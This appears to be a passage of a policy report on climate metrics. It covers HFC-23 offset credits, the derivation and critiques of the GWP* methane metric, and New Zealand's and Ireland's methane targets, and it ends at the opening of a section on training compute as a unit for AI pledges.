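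The profit also gave factories a reason to produce more of the gas. A plant that raised its by-product rate from 1.3 per cent, which the chemical company DuPont had achieved, to 3 per cent would more than double its credits per kilogram of refrigerant. To prevent this, the CDM's managers admitted only existing plants, based each plant's baseline on its output in the early 2000s and capped the rate at 3 per cent. The 11 plants in Wara's study reported an average rate of 2.99 per cent. Their production had also grown by 50 per cent during the baseline years, compared with a forecast of 33 per cent, though Wara could not tell whether they were anticipating credits or meeting demand. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found more direct evidence in the project data, which showed that plants made significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits.

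If a plant earned credits for destroying gas that it would not otherwise have made, each of those credits let a buyer emit a tonne of carbon dioxide that was not offset. But Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that plants also destroyed some HFC-23 without earning credits for it, because baselines stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew. They conclude that the two errors probably almost cancelled out for 12 projects in China and Mexico, so the credits would have had little net effect on emissions.

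Their conclusion depends on what the plants would have emitted without the CDM, which nobody could observe. In the three scenarios in Munnings and colleagues, HFC-23 emissions in developing countries from 2002 to 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes. At a factor of 11,700, the difference is about 700 million tonnes of CO2e, more than the 540 million credits that all 19 HFC-23 projects had received by July 2015. Liberia's kind of pledge also depends on an uncertain forecast, but here the forecast was used to create credits that could be sold.

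In response, China taxed the revenue from its HFC-23 projects at 65 per cent. From December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using the credits. IISD (2011) reported that the European Commission had adopted a ban in June 2011, to take effect in the EU's trading system in May 2013. The ban also covered credits for nitrous oxide from nylon production. According to IEMA's *EU Regulation 550/2011 published 8 June* (2011), the high returns had raised concern that they encouraged factories to keep making HCFC-22, a greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer. By then HFC-23 projects dominated the CDM, and they received about a third of all the credits it issued up to 2015.

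A cheaper alternative already existed. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* recommends paying factories the extra cost of destroying the gas plus a reasonable return, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund estimates that it has prevented emissions at an average of $0.07 per tonne of CO2e, according to EIA's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024). The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol and requires countries that ratify it to destroy the by-product as far as practicable. EIA nevertheless reports that the protocol's parties have been discussing carbon credits again, this time to pay for collecting and destroying old refrigerants.

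## Calculating warming-equivalent emissions with GWP*

GWP100 gives a tonne of methane the same weight whether it comes from a long-established herd or from a gas field that opened last year. As a result, the IPCC estimates that it overstates the warming effect of constant emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 and understates that of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the source's first 20 years. Raising or lowering methane's factor would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

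GWP* keeps the usual factor but compares a country's emissions now with its emissions 20 years ago:

CO2-we = GWP100 × (4.53 × emissions now − 4.25 × emissions 20 years ago)

GWP* expresses emissions as warming-equivalent emissions (CO2-we), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have roughly the same effect on temperature. Carbon dioxide needs no conversion, and nitrous oxide, which lasts for more than a century, is still converted using GWP100. For methane, officials need only two figures from the national inventory.

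### From one pulse to two coefficients

Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, and several colleagues published the basic idea in 2016. Methane from a new herd eventually settles at a steady level, so it causes a lasting forcing much like that of a one-off release of carbon dioxide. A lasting increase of 1 tonne of methane a year can therefore be matched with a single release of carbon dioxide, whose size follows from GWP100:

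28 × 100 years = 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide

Over a century the new source emits 100 tonnes of methane, or 2,800 tonnes of CO2e. Emitting that much carbon dioxide evenly over the century would cause about the same forcing at the end. The timing of carbon dioxide emissions makes little difference to the final temperature, so the researchers treated the whole amount as emitted at the start.

*A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) named the method GWP* and spread the release over 20 years, making it 140 tonnes a year. This follows the temperature more closely and stops the annual figures from jumping whenever emissions change. A source counts as zero once its emissions have been constant for 20 years.

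Zero is slightly too low, because the deep ocean takes centuries to catch up with an increase in forcing and the surface keeps warming a little in the meantime. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, therefore gave the change in emissions a weight of 0.75 and the emissions themselves a weight of 0.25:

CO2-we = GWP100 × (0.75 × 100 × change over 20 years ÷ 20 + 0.25 × emissions now)

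This simplifies to 4 times the emissions now minus 3.75 times those of 20 years ago. To find the weights, the researchers used the FaIR model to calculate the warming in three methane scenarios from 1900 to 2100. They then looked for the weights that made the running total of CO2-we follow the temperature most closely. The best weight for current emissions was 0.32, 0.20 or 0.23, depending on the scenario, and they used the average. They also made the two weights add up to 1, so that a new source has the same total over 100 years as it does with GWP100.

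The current coefficients come from Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*. They wanted to derive the formula from forcing alone, without fitting it to modelled temperatures. They found that, over periods of 30 to 200 years, the forcing from past carbon dioxide emissions behaves roughly as if it declined by 0.33 per cent a year.

This decline exposes a small error in the 2019 version. Consider a new methane source worth 1 tonne of CO2e a year. GWP100 treats it as 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide spread evenly over a century, and by the end the decline has reduced their forcing to that of 85 fresh tonnes. The 2019 formula also produces 100 tonnes, but 75 of them come near the start and have longer to decline, so the forcing at the end is only that of 75 fresh tonnes. The correction is the ratio of the two:

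85 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.13

Smith and colleagues express it as a function of the weight for current emissions, s, which is 0.25:

(1 − e^(−s ÷ (1 − s))) ÷ s ≈ 1.13

Multiplying 4 and 3.75 by this number gives 4.53 and 4.25, apart from rounding. The table shows each version's results for a new source emitting 1 million tonnes of methane a year, using a factor of 28.

| Version | Coefficient for emissions now | Coefficient for emissions 20 years ago | First 20 years (million tonnes of CO2-we a year) | Later years (million tonnes of CO2-we a year) |
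|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | 5 | 140 | 0 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3.75 | 112 | 7 |
| 2021 | 4.53 | 4.25 | 127 | 8 |

All three versions are still in use. The IPCC slides on metrics give 108 and 6.75 tonnes for each tonne of methane, based on the 2019 coefficients and a factor of 27. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively* uses 128 for current emissions and 120 for emissions 20 years ago. Both figures already include methane's unrounded GWP100 of 28.4.

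Smith and colleagues report that the correction improves the match with modelled warming when emissions fall steeply and worsens it when they stay high. The 2019 version had matched the high-emission scenarios by coincidence, because extra methane causes less warming per tonne when the air already contains a lot of it. They concede that it is debatable whether a correction of around 10 per cent is worth the trouble. The 20-year interval reflects methane's lifetime, since most of the forcing from a new source builds up within about two lifetimes. A shorter interval would suit a gas that lasts only a few years, but they recommend 20 years throughout for simplicity.

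### Constant, new and falling emissions

Suppose a country emits 1 million tonnes of methane a year and emitted the same amount 20 years ago:

28 × (4.53 × 1 − 4.25 × 1) ≈ 8 million tonnes of CO2-we

If it emitted nothing 20 years ago, the result is much larger:

28 × (4.53 × 1 − 4.25 × 0) ≈ 127 million tonnes of CO2-we

Under GWP100, both sources count as 28 million tonnes of CO2e. That figure is too high by a factor of 3.6 for the constant source and too low by a factor of 4.5 for the new one, which agrees with the IPCC's ranges.

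If the country instead reduces its emissions from 1 million to 0.7 million tonnes over 20 years, the result in the final year is negative:

28 × (4.53 × 0.7 − 4.25 × 1) ≈ −30 million tonnes of CO2-we

Some of the country's older methane has broken down without being replaced, so the temperature falls as it would if someone had removed 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, though the country has removed none. The country still emits 19.6 million tonnes of CO2e, and that much carbon dioxide would cause further warming.

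GWP* can also be the stricter method. Lynch and colleagues calculate that the two methods give the same total when methane emissions grow by about 1 per cent a year. When emissions grow faster, the total in CO2-we is higher than the total in CO2e.

Warming is roughly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so a running total of CO2-we can be converted into degrees. *Retrospective and projected warming-equivalent emissions from global livestock and cattle* cites the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The new source's emissions over its first 20 years total about 2,540 million tonnes of CO2-we, or roughly a thousandth of a degree. Converting its CO2e the same way would give less than a quarter of that warming.

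Lynch and colleagues tested the running total by changing the order of cuts. In their model a country emits carbon dioxide and methane at constant rates, then stops one after 50 years and the other after 100. The totals in CO2e are the same in either order, but the modelled temperatures differ. Stopping methane first cools the planet quickly, but carbon dioxide then warms it again for another 50 years, and the final temperature is higher than if carbon dioxide had stopped first. The total in CO2-we reproduces this difference. Cutting methane first therefore doesn't make up for delaying cuts to carbon dioxide, because the carbon dioxide emitted during the delay stays in the air.

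GWP* also changes the apparent effect of existing pledges. Allen and colleagues compared the first round of Paris pledges with a scenario without climate policy. If governments kept those pledges, emissions in 2030 would be 18 per cent lower in CO2e but 28 per cent lower under GWP*, which implies that these gases would be warming the planet 28 per cent more slowly in that year.

### The rate of decline that gives zero

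The result is zero when the two terms in the bracket are equal:

4.53 × emissions now = 4.25 × emissions 20 years ago

emissions now ÷ emissions 20 years ago = 4.25 ÷ 4.53 ≈ 0.938

Methane emissions therefore have to fall by about 6 per cent over 20 years, or 0.3 per cent a year, to achieve temperature neutrality, or "no additional warming". A country that keeps to this path adds almost nothing to the warming its methane already causes.

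Cain and colleagues reach the same rate from the physics of the ocean. In a standard experiment, carbon dioxide rises gradually until it has doubled after 70 years. With representative values, the planet is then 1.6°C warmer and will eventually be 2.75°C warmer. The remaining 1.15°C arrives slowly, with a time scale of 239 years. Just after the doubling, the warming therefore grows each year by this fraction of itself:

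1.15 ÷ (239 × 1.6) ≈ 0.003

To keep the temperature steady, the forcing has to decline at about that rate, and methane emissions have to decline with it.

The required rate of decline is uncertain. When the researchers varied the climate's sensitivity and the ocean's time scale within plausible limits, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 per cent a year, or between 2 and 15 per cent over 30 years. The rate also depends on how emissions have changed in the past. A country whose emissions have risen quickly in recent decades would have to cut them faster than one whose herds grew over several centuries, because the climate has had less time to adjust to the increase.

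### Two countries that emit the same amount

Suppose countries A and B each emit 0.5 million tonnes of methane a year. Over the past 20 years, A's emissions have fallen from 1 million tonnes a year, while B's have risen from 0.25 million. Each country had emitted at its earlier rate for the 50 years before that, and had emitted no methane before then.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Methane 20 years ago (million tonnes) | 1.0 | 0.25 |
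| Methane now (million tonnes) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| This year's emissions (million tonnes of CO2e) | 14 | 14 |
| This year's emissions (million tonnes of CO2-we) | −56 | +34 |
| Running total over all 70 years (million tonnes of CO2-we) | 2,260 | 1,070 |

The annual figures correctly show that A is now lowering the temperature and B is raising it. But if both governments had promised net-zero emissions measured with GWP*, A could emit 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide this year and keep its promise. B would have to remove 34 million tonnes from the air, although its herds are no larger than A's. If both then held their methane constant, A's result would stay negative for another 18 years, because GWP* would still compare its emissions with the higher ones of 20 years earlier.

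The running total puts the two in the opposite order. A's methane has contributed about twice as much to today's warming as B's, because A emitted much more in the past.

### Whether GWP* rewards past emissions

Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner criticised national use of GWP* in 2019. They argued that it would disadvantage most developing countries, since many of them resemble country B. They compared it to grandfathering, the practice of giving polluters rights in proportion to what they already emit. Rogelj told the climate news site Carbon Brief that a country with a high starting point could earn credits for minor and unambitious cuts (Dwyer, 2025, *Q&A*). He does not dispute the physics. One remedy he suggests is to apply GWP* to the world as a whole and give each country a methane budget in proportion to its population.

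*Comment on 'Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (Cain, Shine and colleagues, 2021) argues that the unfairness comes from the target, not from the way of measuring warming. GWP* does not oblige governments to aim for zero CO2-we or to start counting only 20 years ago. Negotiators can hold A responsible for its past by using the running total, which annual figures in CO2e don't provide. They can also compare countries' methane emissions per person in tonnes, without converting them.

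Lynch and colleagues also point out that carbon dioxide gets the same lenient treatment. When a country that grew rich on coal reaches net zero, other governments count this as success and do not ask it to remove the carbon dioxide it has already emitted, even though those emissions keep warming the planet, as a slowly shrinking herd does. They think GWP100 could also be unfair, because it may lead people to expect long-standing methane emitters to undo past warming while carbon dioxide emitters only have to stop adding to it.

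The comparison holds for temperature but is less convincing as a guide to what a country should do. Country A may still have cheap ways to cut its methane, and a target of zero CO2-we would not require it to use them. Caspar Donnison of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another scientist in Dwyer's article, considers the phrase "no additional warming" misleading because the herd still sustains the warming it has caused. Allen and his colleagues warned in 2018 that constant high emissions could be an important contribution to warming, and an opportunity to reduce it, even though their formula then counted them as zero. Allen now says, correctly, that "no metric tells you what to do", but a government that replaces CO2e with CO2-we in an existing target changes what the target requires it to do.

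Rogelj and Schleussner found national results very sensitive to arbitrary choices such as the 20-year interval. Cain and colleagues say that a different interval changes only the years in which the CO2-we appears, not the total. They suspect that their critics applied the formula incorrectly.

### Whether it fits the Paris goals

Schleussner, Rogelj and others also share Climate Analytics' objection that a new metric would change what governments agreed in Paris. World figures show by how much. People emitted about 353 million tonnes of methane in 2012, according to Lynch and colleagues. Suppose the world cuts its emissions from 350 million to 245 million tonnes over 20 years:

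28 × (4.53 × 245 − 4.25 × 350) ≈ −10,600 million tonnes of CO2-we

With GWP*, the world could emit 10.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the final year and still report a balance. With GWP100, it would have to remove 6.9 billion tonnes to offset the remaining methane. The GWP* allowance would be temporary, because once methane emissions had been constant for 20 years, the world would have to remove 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to stay in balance.

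If the world maintains net zero in CO2e while still emitting methane, it slowly cools. Net zero in CO2-we only holds the temperature steady, as a 2022 study quoted by Dwyer points out. The difference is considerable for a world that has overshot 1.5°C, because only net zero in CO2e would bring the temperature back down.

Cain and colleagues answer that only the parties can interpret the Paris Agreement, and that the parties' 2018 decision on GWP100 covers reporting emissions, not setting targets. They add that GWP100 itself has changed, with methane's factor ranging from 21 to 34. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement has a temperature goal, so they consider it reasonable to use a measure that follows temperature.

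This is a good answer to the claim that the agreement rules out GWP*, but it does not address the practical problem Rogelj describes to Dwyer. Governments set their existing targets in CO2e, and those targets would change meaning if recalculated in CO2-we. Rogelj would accept GWP* in a system designed for it from the start, with safeguards against unfair results. The 2022 study calls such a restart a "bold ask".

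### Whether it is a metric at all

Malte Meinshausen and Zebedee Nicholls object that GWP* is a small climate model rather than an emissions metric. The IPCC defines an emissions metric by the effect of a unit mass of gas, released as a single pulse or as a lasting step in the yearly rate. With GWP100, a trader can convert a tonne of methane without knowing where it came from. With GWP*, the same 0.5 million tonnes gives −56 for country A and +34 for country B, and no single conversion factor applied to this year's emissions could produce both results.

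However, the formula treats every tonne of methane alike. *Ensuring that offsets and other internationally transferred mitigation outcomes contribute effectively*, which uses the coefficients 128 and 120, describes a tonne of methane as a release of 128 tonnes of carbon dioxide now and a removal of 120 tonnes in 20 years. A's result is negative because the removals due this year for its earlier methane exceed the releases for this year's methane. The objection therefore applies more to using a single year's total as a measure of that year's emissions than to the conversion of each tonne.

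Even so, the delayed removal would make trading awkward. Suppose a company emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and pays a farmer to emit 7.9 tonnes less methane in the same year. Under GWP*, using a GWP100 of 28 for methane, the cut at first counts as 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Twenty years later, about 940 tonnes of that credit are removed, because the methane would have gone by then anyway, while much of the carbon dioxide is still there. The farmer would have to keep making cuts to offset the emission permanently, and someone would have to monitor the farm for decades.

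Allen tells Dwyer that people could forget about GWP* and use a climate model instead, and that the formula is only a handy way of calculating warming. People still disagree about whether governments should write the result into their targets. In June 2025 a group of climate scientists published an open letter advising against it. When Dwyer's article appeared that October, no country used GWP* in its reporting or targets, though New Zealand and Ireland were considering the underlying idea.

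The two camps agree on one change to pledges. In *Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases in emission targets*, Allen, Peters and colleagues (2022) call for governments to state the contributions of the two groups of gases separately, a proposal close to that of Denison and colleagues. The paper's co-authors include Cain and Lynch from one camp and Rogelj and Schleussner from the other.

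## Setting a national methane target

A government can include methane in a single CO2e target, set a separate target in tonnes of methane, or aim for temperature neutrality, which means cutting emissions only enough to stop them adding to warming. The choice matters most in rich countries with large herds. New Zealand has had a separate methane target since 2019 and weakened it in 2025. Ireland's official climate advisers have proposed temperature neutrality.

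Under a single target, farmers can emit more methane if power stations emit less carbon dioxide. A separate methane target rules out this exchange, so the government has to decide in advance how much of the total emissions cut will come from farms.

A country can apply temperature neutrality to methane alone, to set a separate methane target. It can also apply it to all its gases together, which allows a fall in methane to offset continued carbon dioxide emissions. Dwyer quotes a 2019 warning about this from Michelle Cain, one of the scientists behind GWP*. She wrote that if New Zealand cut its methane by 24 per cent, it could declare itself climate-neutral almost immediately, which would be "a free pass to all the other sectors".

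### New Zealand's target and its two reviews

New Zealand's 2019 law treats biogenic methane, which comes from farms and waste, separately from all other greenhouse gases. The others have to reach net zero by 2050. Biogenic methane had to fall 10 per cent below its 2017 level by 2030 and 24 to 47 per cent below it by 2050.

The range for 2050 matches one in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. *Methane science and target review* (Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues, 2024) explains that agricultural methane fell by 24 to 47 per cent between 2010 and 2050 in the middle half of the scenarios that met the 1.5°C goal. These were illustrative figures for the world, not requirements for any one country.

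Two reviews of the target came out in December 2024. The Climate Change Commission, an independent body that advises the government, recommended cutting methane by at least 35 to 47 per cent. It also recommended that net emissions of the other gases, including those from international shipping and aviation, fall below zero to −20 million tonnes of CO2e. The Commission's *Commission delivers first review of the 2050 target* (2024) gives its reasons: the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5°C, the effects of warming were more severe and arriving sooner than expected, and other countries were doing more.

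The government set up a panel of five, chaired by Nicola Shadbolt, to conduct the other review under a coalition agreement. The panel had the narrower task of calculating the cut needed for New Zealand's biogenic methane to cause "no additional warming" relative to 2017. Its terms of reference excluded judgements about how to share the burden between sectors or countries.

New Zealand emitted 1.361 million tonnes of biogenic methane in 2017. The table shows what each percentage would allow in 2050, using a factor of 28 for the last column.

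| Cut from 2017 | Where the figure appears | Methane allowed (million tonnes a year) | Million tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Lower end of the 2025 target | 1.17 | 32.8 |
| 24% | Lower end of the 2019 target, upper end of the 2025 target | 1.03 | 29.0 |
| 35% | Lower end of the Commission's advice | 0.88 | 24.8 |
| 47% | Upper end of the 2019 target and of the Commission's advice | 0.72 | 20.2 |

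### How the panel reached 14 to 15 per cent

Shadbolt and colleagues ran the FaIR climate model with and without New Zealand's biogenic methane and took the difference in global temperature as the warming that this methane causes. They repeated this for many paths of New Zealand's emissions, combined with eight scenarios for the rest of the world. A path passed the test if the warming from this methane was no higher in 2050 than in 2017.

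The answer depended heavily on what other countries do. New Zealand would have to cut its methane by 24 per cent if the world limits warming to 1.5°C, by 14 per cent if warming stays below 2°C, and by 15 per cent in the middle-of-the-road scenario, which is closest to current emissions and pledges. In three scenarios with high emissions elsewhere, a cut of 1 per cent was enough, and New Zealand had already made it by 2022.

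A country has to do less if others do less because an extra tonne of methane adds less warming when the air already contains a lot of it. Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions* quotes Laura Revell, a member of the panel, who compares this to adding water to a soaked sponge. Total warming would be higher in the high-emission world, but New Zealand's share of it would be smaller.

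The result is a fairly robust answer to the panel's question. Raising or lowering New Zealand's whole emissions record by 16 per cent made no material difference. Myles Allen, who also helped to create GWP*, checked the draft with an older IPCC model. His *Review of Shadbolt et al, Methane Science and Target Review* finds that a cut of about 11 per cent from 2022, or 12 per cent from 2017, returns the warming to its 2017 level. Allen discloses that a meat company supports one of his doctoral students and that junior members of his group worked on a 2023 study for New Zealand's farm organisations. That study found that cuts of 8 to 27 per cent from 2020 would be enough, depending on the scenario. The study's figure for a low-emission world is higher than the panel's, so there is no sign here that farm money lowered the estimates.

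Allen was more concerned that readers would misunderstand the question. Under the panel's definition, the warming from New Zealand's methane can rise above its 2017 level before falling back, and it does in every scenario. He also suggested stressing that any additional warming comes on top of what New Zealand had already caused by 2017, which is substantial per person.

### Why the government chose 14 to 24 per cent

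The government announced the new range in October 2025 and introduced a bill on 8 December. Eight days later, the bill became law as the Parliament of New Zealand's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025). The target for 2030 stays at 10 per cent. Ministers must commission another review of the 2050 target, which must report by the end of 2040 and consider, among other things, whether a single percentage would be better than a range. There was no public consultation on the bill, according to the Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2025).

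The Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the reasons. The government judged the options by their effect on the economy, their contribution to the 1.5°C goal and their feasibility. Farming, forestry and fishing produce about a tenth of New Zealand's GDP and more than four fifths of its goods exports. The government expected the Commission's target to harm agriculture and speed up the conversion of pasture to forest, and considered its own range achievable with technology and policies already planned.

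The modelling behind this shows little about the cost of a stricter methane target, because its estimates are for the Commission's whole package, which includes the target of −20 million tonnes for the other gases. It estimates that if New Zealand adopted that package, GDP in 2050 would be 2.2 per cent below the level expected under the 2019 law, and agricultural output would be 17 per cent below. The benefit to GDP of the government's own choice is "small, unquantified".

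The Ministry for the Environment also reports that existing policies would cut methane by around 25 per cent by 2050, so even the upper end of the new range is a slightly smaller cut than the government already expected. Compared with existing policies, the Commission's package would reduce the warming caused by New Zealand by 3.1 to 4.9 per cent in 2050 and by roughly 20 to 27 per cent in 2100, while the new range would not change it.

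Farm groups were already arguing for a lower target before the panel reported. Beef + Lamb New Zealand's *Independent Scientific Review on Biogenic Methane Science and Targets positive* calls the panel's figures an improvement but says they would still be hard for farmers to meet. It says that under the 2019 targets, New Zealand's contribution to warming would peak in the 2030s and then decline, while most other countries aim to stop adding to warming only around 2050. It argues that New Zealand could therefore lower its methane targets without losing standing abroad.

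The sector's methane is also hard to cut. In most rich countries, much of the methane comes from fossil fuels and landfills, where cuts are often cheap. In New Zealand, 85 per cent comes from livestock digestion, and farmers have few affordable ways to reduce it without keeping fewer animals. The Paris Agreement says that countries should lower emissions "in a manner that does not threaten food production".

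The critics object mainly to treating "no additional warming" as the goal. One of them told RNZ (2024) that the terms of reference presented this goal as a scientific principle when it was a political choice. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Methane Matters* argues that the terms were too narrow because the panel could not consider fairness or the effect on the rest of the country's climate strategy. It adds that the government might then make a decision that only appeared consistent with the science.

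The panel's work supports them on this point. The panel worked out what would stabilise the warming from New Zealand's methane, but not whether stabilising it is enough. If the government wants both "no additional warming" and a world that stays within 1.5°C, which is the purpose of the 2019 law, the panel's figure is a 24 per cent cut. The lower end of the new range, 14 per cent, fits a world that misses the 1.5°C goal, and it is one point below the cut needed even in the middle-of-the-road scenario.

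The government weakened New Zealand's methane target but left the country's pledges under the Paris Agreement unchanged, and these still cover all gases in a single CO2e total. If farms cut their methane by 14 per cent instead of 24, they would emit 3.8 million more tonnes of CO2e in 2050. To meet a fixed total for that year, other sectors would have to make up the difference, or the government would have to buy credits abroad.

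### Whether New Zealand used GWP*

New Zealand did not adopt GWP*, although Dwyer wrote shortly before the decision that it could become the first country to do so. Shadbolt and colleagues state that they used no emission metric. They worked in tonnes of methane and used the climate model to calculate the temperature. The law sets the target as a percentage of 2017 emissions, which needs no metric either. The national inventory still converts methane to carbon dioxide equivalent with a GWP100 of 28. The amendment mentions "no additional global warming" only in its list of things for the 2040 review to consider.

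New Zealand's target is connected to GWP* by the goal of "no additional warming". Under GWP*, methane emissions count as zero when they fall by about 0.3 per cent a year, or 9 to 10 per cent from 2017 to 2050. The panel's 14 to 15 per cent is stricter because its model includes changes in the atmosphere that the GWP* formula leaves out. New Zealand's decision is therefore open to objections about the goal, but not about GWP* as a metric.

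### Ireland's proposal for temperature neutrality

Irish law commits the country to "climate neutrality" by 2050. In December 2024 the Climate Change Advisory Council, which recommends limits on Ireland's emissions, gave the government options that interpret this as temperature neutrality. According to The Irish Times, as cited by Dwyer, the council did so partly to reduce the disruption the commitment could cause.

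The proposal covers all of Ireland's emissions, not just methane. Its supporters argue that a temperature goal requires only that Ireland stop adding to warming, and that net zero in CO2e would require deeper cuts from farmers.

The most detailed defence of temperature neutrality comes from Wheatley, in a comment on a 2025 study by Colm Duffy of the University of Galway and others. Duffy, Doedens and colleagues (2026) summarise and answer his case in *Reply to Comment on ‘National temperature neutrality, agricultural methane and climate policy’*. Wheatley holds that the relevant measure is Ireland's share of the EU's warming rather than its share of emissions, and that an Irish path to temperature neutrality is consistent with a European path to net zero. He considers climate models a more rigorous guide than GWP100. He also points out that the Council made the demanding assumption that the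 world is on a 1.5°C path. Under temperature neutrality Ireland would cut its methane by 41 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the EU in the scenario he used.

That is a much deeper cut than New Zealand's new target, so temperature neutrality need not be lenient. But Duffy and colleagues argue that the extra methane cuts partly replace cuts in carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, which is the exchange Cain warned about. They add that Ireland's agricultural methane has risen by about 13 per cent since 1990, while the EU's has fallen by more than 20 per cent. Even after the 41 per cent cut, Ireland would emit 67.5 kilograms of methane per person in 2050, over five times the figure for the rest of the EU.

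Their legal objection is hard to answer. EU law requires Ireland to cut its emissions by 42 per cent between 2005 and 2030, measured in CO2e, and defines climate neutrality as net zero for all greenhouse gases. Ireland can't satisfy either rule by showing how its emissions affect temperature. Duffy and colleagues cite a report from Ireland's fiscal watchdog and the Council itself, which estimates that missing EU targets could cost the country as much as €26 billion.

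They also predict a race to the bottom. A European path to net zero assumes a certain effort from every member state, so if Ireland does less, the others have to do more. That gives each of them a reason to adopt temperature neutrality too. The same applies worldwide, because the Council's calculation relies on steep methane cuts in other countries, which might prefer to follow Ireland's example.

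New Zealand's results show that governments have an incentive to expect little from the rest of the world, because the less they expect, the smaller the cut they need for neutrality. How far they would take this is a guess about politics. The Council avoided the worst of this problem by assuming a 1.5°C path whatever happens. However, the world has already left that path, emitting 350 million tonnes of methane in 2023 instead of 324 million. When Duffy and colleagues tested one of the Council's scenarios against a path that stays below 2°C, Ireland's contribution to warming stopped being stable as early as 2056.

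To keep its promise, a government would then have to revise the target as the world changed. The models also lack a standard protocol like the one for GWP100, so two countries could reach different answers from the same emissions.

Duffy and colleagues favour considering separate targets for methane and the long-lived gases, with GWP100 still used for the accounts. They do not claim that Ireland must choose net zero for all gases. Separate targets could ease the burden on farmers in a country where only 43 per cent of farms are economically viable. Two of the paper's co-authors, Hannah Daly and David Styles, served on the working group that supplied scenarios for the Council's advice, so the disagreement extends to people who helped prepare it.

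Dwyer reported in October 2025 that the government still had to settle its carbon budgets for 2031 to 2040. He or she also reported that the climate minister had not formed a definitive view on temperature neutrality. The agriculture department said it supported internationally accepted metrics and that recognising the distinct behaviour of biogenic methane did not mean using GWP*.

### The scientists' letters of 2025 and 2026

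Climate scientists argued in a June 2025 open letter against GWP* that the metric "creates the expectation that current high levels of methane emissions are allowed ...". New Zealand then lowered its methane target without using the metric.

A second statement, with 42 signatories, followed on 21 May 2026. According to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026), it also covers "temperature neutrality" and "no additional warming". The signatories fear that countries and companies with high emissions will use these ideas to justify weaker cuts, which would conflict with the Paris Agreement's equity and temperature goals. This wording fits New Zealand and Ireland better than the first letter's did, because both countries rely on a temperature goal rather than a conversion formula.

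Shadbolt and colleagues, like the defenders of GWP*, reply that net zero also leaves in place the warming a country's carbon dioxide has already caused. But that is no reason to stop at zero additional warming for methane, because its warming can be reversed within decades.

### The Global Methane Pledge

The best-known international target for methane is the Global Methane Pledge, launched at the COP26 climate conference in 2021 and signed by more than 100 countries. Its goal is to cut global methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. The target covers a single gas and uses neither CO2e nor a temperature test, so governments could agree on it without discussing GWP100 or time horizons.

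The pledge's 30 per cent cut is a goal for the whole world, so a country can sign and plan a smaller cut at home, and nobody can calculate from the pledge how much any one signatory should cut. The pledge is still useful for judging national targets. If every country cut its methane by 15 per cent by 2050, as New Zealand might under its new target, the world would make about half of the pledged cut, twenty years after the deadline.

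### What separate reporting would settle

Both camps in the GWP* debate support reporting long-lived and short-lived gases separately within each pledge, a more modest step than setting a separate methane target. Suppose two countries each promise to emit no more than 20 million tonnes of CO2e. The first would emit only carbon dioxide, and the second would emit 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 500,000 tonnes of methane. Once they publish the amount of each gas, anyone can put the amounts into a climate model or convert the methane to CO2e using a different factor.

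This would remove the uncertainty about what a promised total means for temperature. The choice between GWP100, GWP20 and GWP* would also matter much less, because using one would not hide the information needed to calculate the others. Shadbolt and colleagues go further, saying that a country needs no metric if it both reports the gases separately and treats them separately in policy.

A methane figure in tonnes is also easier to compare with measurements of the air. In New Zealand, estimates from atmospheric monitoring differ from the inventory by 3 per cent for the whole country and 8.8 per cent for the South Island, where there are more stations. That agreement is good, but 3 per cent of the country's methane is about 40,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the 14,000 tonnes between a 14 and a 15 per cent cut.

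The argument about fairness would continue in different terms. Duffy and colleagues calculate that Ireland's agricultural methane per person in 2020 was 6.3 times an equal global share. To reach that share, Ireland would have had to cut it by 84 per cent:

1 − 1 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 0.84

Temperature neutrality would require about half of that, and Ireland's farmers could reply that much of their produce feeds people in other countries. Everyone in this dispute can measure methane in the same tonnes, but they disagree about whether to divide those tonnes by population, past emissions or food production, and about which year to start from.

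Even if countries reported each gas separately, they would still have to convert between gases as long as their pledge was a single total. New Zealand is the clearest example, with separate domestic targets for different gases but a single CO2e total in its international pledge. To decide whether to buy credits or seek further methane cuts from farmers, its government still needs to know how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of methane counts as.

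## Training compute as a unit for AI pledges

The nearest thing AI has to a tonne is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication inside a computer chip. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that developers of leading models have increased this number about fourfold a year since 2010, because models with more training compute have generally been more capable. A government could therefore promise that nobody under its authority will train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP.

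### Estimating the compute of a training run

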